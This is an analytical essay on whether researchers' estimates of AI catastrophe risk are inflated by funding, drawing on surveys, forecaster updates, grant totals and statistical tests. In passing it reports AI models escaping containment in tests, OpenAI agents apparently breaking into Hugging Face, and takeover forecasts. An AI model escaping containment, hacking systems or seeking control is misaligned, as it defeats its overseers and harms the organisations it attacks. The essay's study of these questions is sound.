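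Some critics doubt that people who answer 5% believe the risk is 5%. In a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues, people gave extinction probabilities nearly a million times lower when they first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Grace replies that someone who believes the probability is tiny and wants to type a whole number would type 0 or 1 rather than 5. This seems right, but when the way a question is asked can change answers this much, there is good reason not to treat anybody's 5% as precise.

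Most of these problems affect the level of the estimates more than the changes between rounds. If the same funder and wording inflate every round equally, they can't explain a rise. But the response rate fell from 15% in 2023 to 10% in 2024. If the people who stopped replying were slightly less worried than those who continued, the median could have risen from 5% to 10% without anyone changing their mind.

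People also distort the result when they repeat it. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns against building superintelligence, describes the median view as a 10% chance that AI "kills us all", which leaves out disempowerment. Grace says she doesn't know how much of the probability is for literal extinction, and some write-in answers suggest that the share is low.

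### Dates and risk estimates moved at different times

Researchers surveyed in 2016 gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2061. In the 2022 survey that date was 2060, although OpenAI had released GPT-3 in the meantime and the researchers presumably knew about it. Over what AI Impacts calls "an eventful fourteen months" before the next survey, in October 2023, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, Google released Bard, and Anthropic released the first two versions of Claude. In that survey, the 50% date moved thirteen years closer, to 2047.

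The median risk estimate didn't change in those fourteen months. It rose over the next fourteen, when the 50% date moved by only five years. This is surprising if you expect risk estimates to jump whenever AI improves.

The median risk estimate may not have risen because the general question has no deadline, so a researcher can expect powerful AI sooner without thinking it more dangerous. The median may also have hidden a gradual increase, since so many people answer in round numbers. And the 2023 jump in the date was less dramatic than it looks. For the 32 concrete tasks that appeared in both rounds, the expected dates moved earlier by an average of only one year, and eleven moved later.

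The flat median in 2023 is some evidence against one version of the incentive-inflation hypothesis, that academics give whatever estimate would improve their standing with colleagues. Two widely signed public letters made worrying about AI much more respectable that year, so the median should have risen if this version were true. But respondents' use of round numbers could have hidden this increase too, and anonymous respondents have little reason to try to impress their colleagues.

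No AI Impacts round yet covers 2026, when, according to TVW, AI models were reported to have escaped containment in tests and hacked into real companies. The closest substitute is a Cybernews poll of 103 AI researchers, run from 1 to 9 October 2026. According to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, just over four in ten gave at least a 10% chance of a catastrophe caused by AI this century, compared with 51% on the comparable question in the 2024 AI Impacts round. The poll's small sample gives it a margin of error of about ten percentage points, and the two questions differ. Estimates may therefore have moved modestly in either direction, but a huge jump among ordinary researchers looks unlikely.

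### Forecasters who publish their changes

Surveys compare groups whose members change from round to round. Tracking individuals who publish repeated estimates avoids that problem, although most of those estimates are of dates rather than risk.

In 2021, Joe Carlsmith published an estimate of about 5% for the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070. He raised it to more than 10% in 2022, before ChatGPT came out. He worked for Open Philanthropy both times, so a change of employer can't explain the increase. Between 2020 and 2022, his colleague Ajeya Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI (AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did) from about 2050 to about 2040. Both revisions were in the more alarming direction, while the surveyed researchers' date barely moved. Two revisions are too few to show whether Carlsmith and Cotra saw what was coming earlier than most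 people did, or whether working for an employer that worried about AI influenced how they read the news.

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland have published more changes to their estimates than almost anyone. Their nonprofit, the AI Futures Project, is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and improve very rapidly. Kokotajlo's median estimate for when this "intelligence explosion" would happen had moved from 2027 to 2028 by the time the scenario came out in 2025. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that the team kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still considered it the most likely year, "and because it would be annoying to change".

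In December 2025 the group's forecasts became even more reassuring. *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had, largely because the forecasters now expected AI to speed up AI research less before that point. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the same milestone earlier, from late 2029 to the middle of 2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported dates only slightly earlier than April's.

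The biggest recent change came in November 2026. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded within days or weeks in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now all think that a "superhuman AI researcher", a system good enough to replace a company's human researchers, will probably arrive in 2027. In August, Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

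In December 2025, the group known for the scenario AI 2027 published a model that gave a later date. This counts against critics' claim that people in this field only ever revise towards alarm. Someone who only wanted attention would probably have kept quiet. Still, forecasters can also gain a reputation for honesty by correcting themselves in public, and a later date doesn't have to mean a lower risk. Kokotajlo could keep his risk estimate of 80% whether he expected the decisive moment in 2027 or 2032.

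Paul Christiano's statements became more urgent in 2026, but they can't be compared as a series of estimates. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes him in September as seeing "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". *Quickly, There’s No Time* (thezvi) reports that in November, after the METR report, he predicted very rapid progress and a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. If Christiano now expects human-level AI much sooner, his estimate of the near-term risk should rise even if his "50/50", which assumes human-level AI, hasn't changed.

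thezvi thinks that many of the November updates were late. Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their own acceleration for months, and he asks whether people really needed three METR staff to tell them the same thing: "You should have made a lot of these updates months ago." The forecasters can reasonably reply that it makes sense to discount a company's account of its own progress until outsiders have looked. But if they could already tell in September that they would be more alarmed by Christmas, they were making a mistake that a statistical test can in principle detect.

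### The test for predictable change

A rational forecaster doesn't expect her estimate to rise or fall on average, because she would already have made any change she expected. If she says 20% today and expects to say 30% next year, she should say 30% now.

She can still expect her estimate to move from 20%. If she is waiting for the result of a safety test, for example, she might see a one-in-three chance of an alarming result that would move her to 40%, and a two-in-three chance of a reassuring one that would move her to 10%. The average of those two estimates, weighted by probability, is (1/3 × 40%) + (2/3 × 10%) = 20%.

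In a 2023 essay, *Predictable updating about AI risk*, Carlsmith applies this principle to people who find the arguments for danger fairly convincing but don't feel frightened. Many of them can guess that they will be more frightened when they meet much smarter AI systems. If they also think that fear will be justified, they should be more worried already.

The principle also limits how far a person can expect her estimate to rise. Someone at 5% who updates rationally should see at most a 50% chance of ever reaching 10%, and at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 50%. Otherwise the average of her possible future estimates would be more than 5%. Carlsmith's rise from 5% to 10% was therefore not unusual. But a person is inconsistent if she says 5% today and is fairly sure that the next generation of models will raise her estimate to 50%.

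The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin developed a related test in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (2021), which looks at how far estimates move as well as in which direction. They measure uncertainty by p(1−p), which is highest at 50% and falls to zero when someone becomes certain either way. For a rational forecaster,

*expected sum of squared changes = expected fall in p(1−p)*

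In the example, the estimate rises by 0.2 one time in three and falls by 0.1 two times in three. The squared changes are 0.04 and 0.01, so their expected value is 0.02. Her uncertainty starts at 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16. It becomes 0.24 after the alarming result and 0.09 after the reassuring one, for an expected value of 0.14, so the expected fall is also 0.02.

The equation holds because news that moves a rational person should, on average, also bring her closer to certainty. Someone who starts at 20% has only 0.16 of uncertainty to resolve. If she then goes from 10% to 40% and back twice, the squares of those four changes already add up to 0.36. One such history could be bad luck, but if many forecasters did this on many separate questions, they would be overreacting. Forecasters who moved much less than the equation requires would be underreacting.

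### What a predictable rise would mean

AI risk estimates could rise predictably without motivated reasoning, though critics might take such a rise as proof of it. Carlsmith's explanation is that people's earlier estimates were too low because they had not taken the arguments seriously enough, and their feelings are now catching up with the arguments.

The direction of drift could distinguish these explanations. If people are merely slow to update, their estimates should keep rising for a while after alarming news and keep falling after reassuring news. The estimates of the motivated reasoner described earlier, who adds an imaginary alarming signal to every real one, should drift upwards after both kinds. In December 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their forecast dates later, which is slight evidence against motivated reasoning in their case.

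If an incentive inflates an estimate by a fixed amount, the estimate should tend to fall as news comes in. In the safety test example, the forecaster gives an alarming result a two-in-three chance if a catastrophe is coming and a one-in-four chance if it isn't. Suppose she puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% but the evidence supports 5%. The alarming result will then occur about 27% of the time, less often than she expects, and her estimate after the test will average about 18%. Over many such questions, inflated estimates would fall towards the truth.

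Researchers' estimates of AI risk have stayed flat or risen since 2016, and Carlsmith's has risen. Taken alone, this is weak evidence that the early estimates were not badly inflated, because there has been only one sequence of AI news. Even an inflated estimate can easily rise for a few years if the news happens to be alarming.

### Why a few published numbers are not enough

The test needs far more data than anyone has published. Suppose each real report doubles or halves the motivated reasoner's odds with equal chance, while her imaginary signal always multiplies them by 1.2. On the log-odds scale, each report moves her by 0.69 up or down, and her bias adds 0.18. After *n* reports, her bias has added 0.18*n*, while luck typically accounts for about 0.69√*n*. Her bias reaches twice the typical effect of luck only after about 58 reports.

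Carlsmith's two numbers give one change. Collecting one change from each of 58 people wouldn't solve the problem, because they would mostly be reacting to the same events, such as the METR report. The thousands of answers to the AI Impacts surveys have the same weakness. They also come from different people in each round, and a rule about how one person's beliefs should change need not hold for the median of a changing group.

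Kokotajlo and Lifland have published more changes, but these are to median dates, and even a perfectly rational forecaster can expect her median to move. Suppose she thinks a milestone has a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 and a 40% chance of arriving in 2040. Her median is 2027. If that year ends without the milestone, her median moves to 2040, and no outcome would move it earlier. She can therefore expect her median to get later on average. The test works for dates only if forecasters give the probability that something will happen before a fixed deadline, and keep the same deadline when they update.

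People also choose when to publish, and someone whose estimate has doubled is more likely to write about it than someone whose estimate hasn't changed, so the public record probably exaggerates how much estimates move. Panels that ask the same people the same questions on a schedule avoid this problem, and the Forecasting Research Institute now runs one, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Individual forecasters rarely publish an update when little has changed, but Lifland and colleagues did in August 2026, in a long post saying that their dates "haven't changed much".

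## Did estimates rise and fall with funding?

If grants inflate AI risk estimates, people in the AI safety field should have raised their estimates as donors gave them more money, and by more than researchers who got none of it. Donors' published grant records show roughly when the money arrived, but what the recipients thought at the time is much harder to find out, because surveys of them are rare and small.

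### How much money there has been

The field spent about $9 million in 2017, and effective altruists were giving it about $40 million in 2019. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, updated in January 2025, uses donors' grant databases to estimate more recent totals. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) gave about $46 million in 2023 and $63.6 million in 2024. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly gives away Jaan Tallinn's money, cut its AI safety grants from about $30 million to $13.2 million between those years. The overview's total for all sources in 2024 was $111.2 million.

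The foundation's own figures are much higher. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives $168 million for 2024, $351 million for 2025, and more than $1 billion expected for 2026, including $352 million in August. Part of the difference is presumably that Coefficient includes security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people), while the overview tries to count only research on the risks from advanced AI. Comparing the overview's figure for 2024 with Coefficient's figure for 2025 would make its giving appear to have risen more than fivefold in a year, when it roughly doubled by Coefficient's own count.

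Other donors are growing too. *AI safety funder bulletin* lists eleven funders, and its rows add up to about $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026, with some of the money counted twice. Many of the 2026 figures are guesses. For example, the bulletin doubles what Longview Philanthropy, which advises rich donors, reported for the first half of the year. The table below uses the 2025 breakdown for the Survival and Flourishing Fund from JuanGarcia (2025), *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*.

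| Year | Coefficient Giving | Survival and Flourishing Fund | Some other funders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $46M (overview's count) | about $30M | Long-Term Future Fund, about $4M |
| 2024 | $64M (overview's count) or $168M (its own) | $13M | Long-Term Future Fund, about $4M; OpenAI, about $10M |
| 2025 | $351M (its own count) | about $29M | Longview, about $60M; Macroscopic, about $30M |
| 2026 (expected) | over $1B (its own count) | $20M to $40M, all causes | Longview, about $350M; OpenAI Foundation, about $250M; Macroscopic, about $100M |

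### Weiss-Blatt's map of the donors

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, whose research David Sacks used in his attack on the "Doomer Industrial Complex", has published much larger totals. According to Fortune (2025), she had traced half a billion dollars in 2023 and more than $1 billion by November 2025. She has since put the total at nearly $3 billion. Her map covers hundreds of groups that want strict regulation of advanced AI or a halt to it. She traces much of their money to Dustin Moskovitz, Tallinn, the Ethereum creator Vitalik Buterin, and Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed crypto exchange FTX.

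The $3 billion figure combines past grants, transfers between organisations, and projections of future giving. It may give some idea of the size of the network, but it can't be compared with risk estimates year by year. Including transfers counts some money twice. In 2023, for instance, Open Philanthropy gave $3.1 million to the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals. Adding the two funders' grants together would count that money once when the fund received it and again when the fund gave it away. The projections count money that nobody has received yet.

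Weiss-Blatt is right that the money comes from very few people. Coefficient supplied 57% of the overview's total for 2024, and its share of the bulletin's total for 2026 is about the same. A researcher who loses its support has few other funders to turn to. Critics therefore have a good reason to look for bias, though they can't tell from this alone whether there is any.

### What people in the field said

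The earliest useful survey of the field went to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance in August 2020, and 75 replied (Clarke, ac and jonasschuett, 2021, *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*). According to Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, the median probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI was about 10%, or about 25% if nobody made a directed effort to prevent it.

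The second number matters because donors don't necessarily reward the highest estimate. A nonprofit looks most worth funding if the danger is large without its work and much smaller with it. Someone who says that catastrophe is 95% likely whatever anyone does gives donors little reason to give. A wish to please donors might therefore push up the 25% more than the 10%, which critics overlook when they predict that money will raise every estimate.

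*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* also found that 69% of respondents had become less worried about the "Superintelligence" scenario since joining the field. In this scenario, named after Nick Bostrom's book, an AI system improves very rapidly and takes control. The finding is slight evidence against the view that people in the field only talk themselves into more alarm. But the respondents may have come to think that some other AI disaster would happen first, so their overall estimates may not have fallen.

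In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk. They included staff at OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy, MIRI and two university centres, and people who had recently left OpenAI. The first question asked how likely it was that the future's overall value would be "drastically less than it could have been" because humanity had not done enough technical safety research. The second asked how likely the same outcome was because AI systems had not done what the people deploying them intended. The 44 people who replied gave a median of 20% and a mean of about 30% for the first question, and a median of 30% and a mean of about 40% for the second.

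Some readers objected that "drastically less" was unclear. Bensinger would have counted a loss of 10% of the future's potential, while others thought nearly all of it had to be lost. On his reading, a respondent could expect humanity to survive and prosper and still answer "yes". Bensinger also warned that his pessimistic views might have influenced respondents who knew them. His colleagues at MIRI raised the average. Their mean answer to the second question was 80%, compared with about 21% for respondents from OpenAI and 28% for everyone who named an employer other than MIRI.

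The latest survey dates from February 2026, before most of that year's surge in grants. The organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting for leaders in the field, asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. The answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine people said 70% or more.

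One critic complained that the organisers had chosen guests partly because they agreed with a particular set of ideas, told them to read memos promoting those ideas, and then presented their answers as the views of the field's leaders. An organiser agreed that the guest list was selective but said many people had probably answered before reading the memos. Another critic listed schools of thought that the summit might have missed, including MIRI, campaigners for a pause and academic machine learning. An attendee thought about half of them had been decently represented. Some of the missing schools are more worried than the average guest and others are less worried, so it is unclear which way a more representative guest list would have moved the median.

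The attendees' other answers give little sign that they were trying to attract money. They leaned slightly towards spending less on preventing misaligned AI from taking over, the danger critics usually accuse them of exaggerating. In their memos for the summit, they broadly agreed that the field was short of talented people rather than funding. If they were right, an individual researcher may have had less need to impress donors in 2026 than in 2021, even though much more money was available.

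### Comparing the changes

Difference-in-differences compares the change in a group exposed to something with the change in a group that was not. Here the exposed group is people in AI safety, and the comparison group is the machine-learning authors in the AI Impacts surveys, whose median went from 5% to 10%. Both groups could read the same capability news, so subtracting one change from the other should remove its effect:

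*apparent funding effect = insiders' change − machine-learning authors' change*

The machine-learning authors' estimates rose from 5% to 10%, or by 0.75 in log-odds. If the insiders started at the 20% from Bensinger's first question, their estimates rose by only 0.29 to reach 25%, and the apparent funding effect is 0.29 − 0.75 = −0.46. If they started at the 30% from his second question, their estimates fell by 0.25, and the apparent effect is −0.25 − 0.75 = −1.00. In either case the gap between the groups narrowed, because the insiders' odds were about five or eight times the machine-learning authors' in 2021, depending on the question, and three times in the latest surveys.

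A simple funding effect would have widened the gap between insiders' estimates and those of people who received no funding, because more money was available by early 2026 than in 2021.

But the result depends on using Bensinger's survey as the starting point. Clarke and colleagues had surveyed a similar population nine months earlier and found a median estimate of 10%.

| Insiders' starting point | Insiders' change to 25% | Machine-learning authors' change | Apparent funding effect |
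|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020: 10% | +1.10 | +0.75 | +0.35 |
| May 2021, first question: 20% | +0.29 | +0.75 | −0.46 |
| May 2021, second question: 30% | −0.25 | +0.75 | −1.00 |

With the 2020 survey as the baseline, the gap widened, as the critics would expect. The two early surveys differ by 0.81 to 1.35 in log-odds, which is more than the machine-learning authors' estimates moved between 2016 and 2024. The field is unlikely to have become so much more alarmed in nine months, so most of the difference probably comes from who answered and how the question was asked.

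One of the 43 respondents who named an employer in 2020 worked at MIRI, compared with five of the 27 in 2021. The 2020 survey also gave people a list of probabilities to choose from, with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low answers seem more normal. But its very broad definition of a catastrophe should have raised the median. The definition covered cases where AI was only one contributing factor and, read literally, even a nuclear war that a well-designed AI could have prevented.

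The 2026 question is no better matched. It asked about extinction or disempowerment from any cause, so part of the 25% may come from nuclear war or pandemics. It also had a deadline of 2100, which Bensinger's questions lacked. The first difference would tend to raise the estimate and the second to lower it, but nobody knows by how much. Chance adds more uncertainty. Half of the answers lay between 14% and 50%, so even if the 59 respondents had been a random sample of the field's leaders, the true median could easily have been anywhere from about 20% to 35%.

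### What the comparison assumes

Even with perfect surveys, the calculation would work only if the two groups' estimates would have changed by the same amount without the funding. This is doubtful, because people in AI safety already expected AI to improve quickly, so ChatGPT and its successors probably surprised them less than they surprised other researchers. If so, the gap between the groups should have narrowed even if funding had no effect, and this narrowing could offset a real funding effect.

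Funding may have influenced the machine-learning authors too. Donors pay for research, journalism and campaigns meant to change what other people think about AI. If those efforts helped move the authors' estimates from 5% to 10%, then the money raised estimates in both groups, and subtracting one change from the other hides part of its effect.

The last published AI Impacts round, in December 2024, also took place fourteen months before the summit survey. If the machine-learning authors' estimates rose again in those months, the gap narrowed by more than calculated.

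Newcomers could also have pulled down the insiders' average. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, thezvi (2025), a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, recalls that he struggled to find worthy applications in 2021 and found an abundance in 2024. Suppose 100 people in the field had an average estimate of 30%, and the arrival of money raised each person's estimate by ten percentage points. If 150 newcomers with an average of 15% then joined, the new average would be (100 × 40% + 150 × 15%) / 250 = 25%. The average would have fallen by five percentage points even though the money had inflated every original member's estimate.

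Dilution by newcomers is probably less of a problem for the summit survey than for a survey of the whole field, because the summit was for leaders, who are less likely to be new. But that also makes the results harder to compare with those of Bensinger's survey, which included researchers of every rank.

A difference-in-differences comparison also cannot detect an incentive that stays the same. If working in AI safety adds a fixed amount to a researcher's log-odds, the subtraction removes it. The comparison tests only whether *more* money makes estimates higher. The incentive that matters may be a researcher's own salary, and she has as much to lose in a poorly funded field as in a well-funded one. The median Open Philanthropy grant for AI safety was about $257,000, according to the overview, and a grant of that size would have been plenty to give a small organisation a reason to please its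 donor.

### The collapse of FTX

Bankman-Fried, a major donor to AI safety, lost his fortune in a business unrelated to AI. His foundation had launched a grantmaking fund in February 2022. FTX Future Fund's *Announcing the Future Fund* promised at least $100 million that year, and possibly $1 billion, for projects to improve humanity's long-term prospects. By 1 September the fund had committed more than $210 million, according to ChainCatcher's *The FTX charity fund Future Fund has committed over $210 million* (2022), although *Future Fund* puts the grants it made at around $100 million. The overview estimates that $32 million went to AI safety between February and August.

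FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, and the fund shut down. Many organisations had to return donations they had received since 11 August. Researchers who depended on the fund suffered a sudden and severe loss of funding for reasons unrelated to whether AI is dangerous.

Nineteen days later, OpenAI released ChatGPT. Suppose that losing a grant lowered a researcher's estimate from 30% to 20%, and ChatGPT then raised it back to 30%. A survey in January 2023 would have shown no change, and her colleagues would have taken this as proof that money didn't affect her estimate.

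Comparing researchers who lost FTX money with safety researchers who had other donors would partly solve this problem, because both groups saw ChatGPT. But nobody seems to have surveyed either group shortly before and after the collapse. The surveys described above took place in 2020, 2021 and 2026. AI Impacts ran surveys before and after the collapse, but it surveyed people who had published machine-learning papers rather than those who lost their funding.

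The shock may also have been too brief to change anyone's mind. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about $30 million to AI safety in 2023, nearly as much as FTX had given in 2022. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* lists five new grantmakers from that year, four of which were committing a combined $8.5 million to $9.7 million, although it was unclear how much of that was additional money. *Historical EA funding data* (2025) found that total effective altruist grantmaking appeared to decline after 2022, while money moved from global health towards AI and other long-term causes. Its author later added data that changed some of the conclusions. A researcher who lost her grant in November could therefore hope for another by the summer, but she would have been competing with everyone else who had lost theirs, which may even have strengthened her incentive to impress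 donors.

### Did alarm bring in the money?

Donors also respond to news about AI. Coefficient says it is giving more partly because many experts now expect transformative AI sooner. The head of its AI safety grantmaking also expects it sooner than before, citing rapid progress in AI capabilities and AI companies' growing revenue. If alarm leads to donations in this way, estimates and funding will rise together even if no researcher has changed an estimate to please a donor.

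AI progress can also raise both risk estimates and funding directly, because when AI companies do well, safety researchers have more to worry about and donors with money in AI have more to give. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz have a lot of their wealth tied up in AI. Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic was worth an estimated $500 million in November 2025, according to Forbes India's *Change agents*, and he and his wife, Cari Tuna, had by then put it into a nonprofit vehicle.

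Some of the growth in giving has little to do with worry about AI. Coefficient is also spending more on farm animal welfare and global health, and *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) announces new money for GiveWell, a charity evaluator that works mostly on the health and incomes of the world's poorest people. An increase in a donor's overall budget is a better test of the incentive-inflation hypothesis than an increase aimed at AI, because new worries about AI are less likely to have caused it. The test is still imperfect, because Coefficient says it is expanding all of its programmes partly to prepare for a surge in donations, much of which would come from AI wealth. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects that wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy once Anthropic and OpenAI go public, according to The Next Web's *The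 nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*.

The order of events helps a little in separating incentives from evidence. Tuna and Moskovitz gave $1 million to the Future of Life Institute to reduce AI risk about a decade ago, and their foundation gave $30 million to OpenAI's nonprofit in 2017. They were evidently worried when the field was tiny, so they can't have been persuaded by a large profession of people who needed funding. But they could still have funded the growth of a profession whose members agreed with them.

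The early surveys are more useful because the median estimates from people in the field were already 10% to 30% in 2020 and 2021, when AI safety received tens of millions of dollars a year rather than hundreds of millions. The money that critics complain about today cannot have caused those estimates. In 2026, when funding was perhaps ten times as high, the median was still within the same range. This counts against the idea that estimates rise in proportion to funding, although having any paid job in the field may still inflate them.

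With one funding figure a year and surveys of insiders five years apart, nobody can tell whether estimates or donations rose first. More frequent data would help. If researchers' estimates usually rose a few months before donations did, it would be more likely that alarm was attracting the money. If they rose only afterwards, and in months without much capability news, the critics would have a stronger case. But even monthly data could mislead, because people can respond to money before it arrives. People in the field have heard that much more AI wealth is coming, and a researcher who hopes to start an organisation with some of it has a reason to sound worried now.

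Funding can also raise estimates legitimately, by paying for research that finds real dangers. Coefficient is a major funder of Redwood Research, a nonprofit whose chief scientist helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Suppose a grant pays for an investigation like this, and the findings raise researchers' risk estimates from 20% to 25%. A study that tracked grants and estimates would correctly report that the grant raised the estimates, even though the researchers were responding to evidence. A critic could reply that donors pay people to look for alarming evidence but not reassuring evidence. To test that, someone would have to examine what the funded researchers set out to find and whether they published results that made AI look safer.

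Chen asks what would happen to AI safety funding if the leading AI companies lost, say, 80% of their value within two years. Donations would probably fall sharply, but the crash would be a poor test of the critics' claim that risk estimates follow funding. Investors would be most likely to abandon AI companies if AI had stopped improving as fast as expected, which would also be a good reason for researchers to worry less.

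## Do unfunded people with similar views give lower estimates?

People who work in AI safety are more worried about AI than other researchers are. In the latest surveys, the median risk estimate was 25% among AI safety leaders and 10% among machine-learning authors. People who think a danger is serious are more likely to take a job working on it, so there would be a gap even if salaries had no influence on opinions.

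A fair test would compare people who are paid to work on AI risk with unpaid people who initially had the same knowledge, accepted the same arguments and were equally worried. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison. A few surveys come close, but they usually control for only one of these factors.

### What would have to be matched

Suppose two students, Clara and Dev, read the same book about AI risk in 2019 and both estimated the risk at 10%. Clara then got a grant to work on AI safety, and Dev became a mathematics teacher. If Clara now says 20% and Dev still says 10%, and hundreds of similar pairs show the same difference, that would support the critics' claim that incentives affect estimates. But the two people in each pair would need to be alike in quite a few ways.

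| What the two people should share | What goes wrong otherwise |
|---|---|
| Concern before anyone paid either of them | Worried people choose safety jobs, so the funded group starts out higher |
| Arguments they accepted before then | Someone who expects AI systems to seek power will give a high estimate whoever pays her |
| Knowledge of machine learning and of safety research | Funded people may be more worried because they have read more |
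| How soon they expect very capable AI | People who expect it sooner usually see more danger |
| Friends and colleagues | People pick up opinions from those around them |
| Other jobs they could get | Someone who could easily leave the field has less to lose if the danger turns out to be small |
| The question, the date and the way they were recruited | The wording alone can double a median |

Clara and Dev are hard to match on knowledge, because she has spent seven years studying AI while he taught algebra. If what she learned raised her estimate, the grant raised it by funding her study, not by biasing her. A researcher could give Dev the evidence that persuaded her, along with the best replies to it, and ask him again. If he also says 20%, her salary explains none of the original gap between their estimates.

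Whether to compare Clara with an unfunded person from the same social circle depends on what the critic thinks biases her estimate. A critic who blames her salary should make that comparison. It would hide the effect of status, though, because the unfunded person wants the same people's approval. Having no grant today also isn't enough to count as unfunded, since a volunteer with three pending applications may have a stronger incentive to sound worried than Clara does.

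### Does knowledge raise concern, or concern knowledge?

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) comes closest to a survey of how knowledge relates to concern. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly people with papers at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and 111 replied. They rated how well they knew various technical terms and how much they agreed with nine statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The results are degrees of agreement rather than probabilities, so they can't be converted into AI risk estimates.

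| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |

On the first two statements, people paid to work on AI risk are the most worried, academics are less so, and people paid to build AI are the least worried. This order would appear if incentives shaped their opinions, but it would also appear if people chose jobs that suited opinions they already held.

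The groups are also small. The averages for safety researchers are all whole numbers divided by seven, so they seem to come from seven people, and the industry averages seem to come from fourteen. With so few people from industry, the difference between them and the academics could easily be due to chance. Most of the safety researchers had taken part in the Cambridge ERA:AI fellowship, which paid for the survey.

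Field's main finding is that the people who knew least about AI safety were the least concerned. "Instrumental convergence" is the idea that an AI system with almost any goal will pursue certain subgoals, such as keeping itself running. Most respondents (63%) had never heard of it or had heard only the name. The better people knew the term, the less they agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated (correlation −0.23). Among those who knew about "scalable oversight", which means supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always just turn AI off, compared with 41% of everyone else.

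Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it. If so, differences in knowledge explain part of the gap between safety researchers and everyone else, and anyone who studied the gap without controlling for knowledge would wrongly attribute that part to pay.

The other reading is that people who are already worried learn the vocabulary. Some of the survey's terms come from people who were already alarmed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, introduced "coherent extrapolated volition" in 2004, and someone who can define it has probably spent time among people who share his worries. Similarly, people who can explain what a rising sign is are more likely to believe in astrology, but not because they know more about the planets.

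The correlation of −0.23 is weak in any case, although Field's conclusion calls it strong. Familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers, and even this may come largely from the seven safety researchers. Suppose they scored two points higher than everyone else on the 0-to-4 familiarity scale, and the standard deviation of the scores was 1.3. Their strong disagreement that the risks are overstated would then produce a correlation of about −0.17, even if familiarity made no difference among the other respondents.

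One part of the survey could in principle tell the two readings apart. Field randomly assigned each person one of four short texts. Three were warnings, by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was a WIRED article that didn't mention extinction. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the warnings had no clearly different effect from the article. This is only weak evidence against the theory that knowledge raises concern, because only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 for each text, and an excerpt that takes less than five minutes to read teaches people little.

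### High estimates without a safety salary

In March 2026, about 180 people attended a public lecture at Harvard by Nate Soares, MIRI's president, on his and Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Of these, 89 completed surveys both before and after the event, and their mean AI risk estimate before he spoke was 50.5%. A month earlier, leaders of the safety field gave a mean estimate of 34% at their own summit.

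Few members of the audience can have had an AI safety salary to protect. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which Soares co-wrote, 22 of the 89 respondents worked outside academia in a field unrelated to science and another 13 were retired. The survey had no question about funding, and some of the 23 who worked in scientific fields outside academia may have worked on AI safety. Respondents also had to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded", which probably raised their estimates. Still, selection can evidently produce very high estimates without grants.

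So the high average among safety researchers is not much evidence of inflation, though salaries may still have an effect. The audience came because of what they already thought, so comparing the two means directly would wrongly suggest that working in AI safety makes people less worried. Unfunded enthusiasts are therefore a poor comparison group unless somebody recorded their opinions before they became enthusiasts.

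The Harvard results also show how selection can hide a connection between knowledge and concern. In Field's sample, people who knew more were somewhat more worried. In the Harvard audience, people's estimates before the talk had no significant relationship with how much they had already read or heard about the arguments. A likely reason is that people who know little about AI risk and don't worry about it rarely attend lectures on extinction, so the uninformed people who do attend are about as worried as the informed ones.

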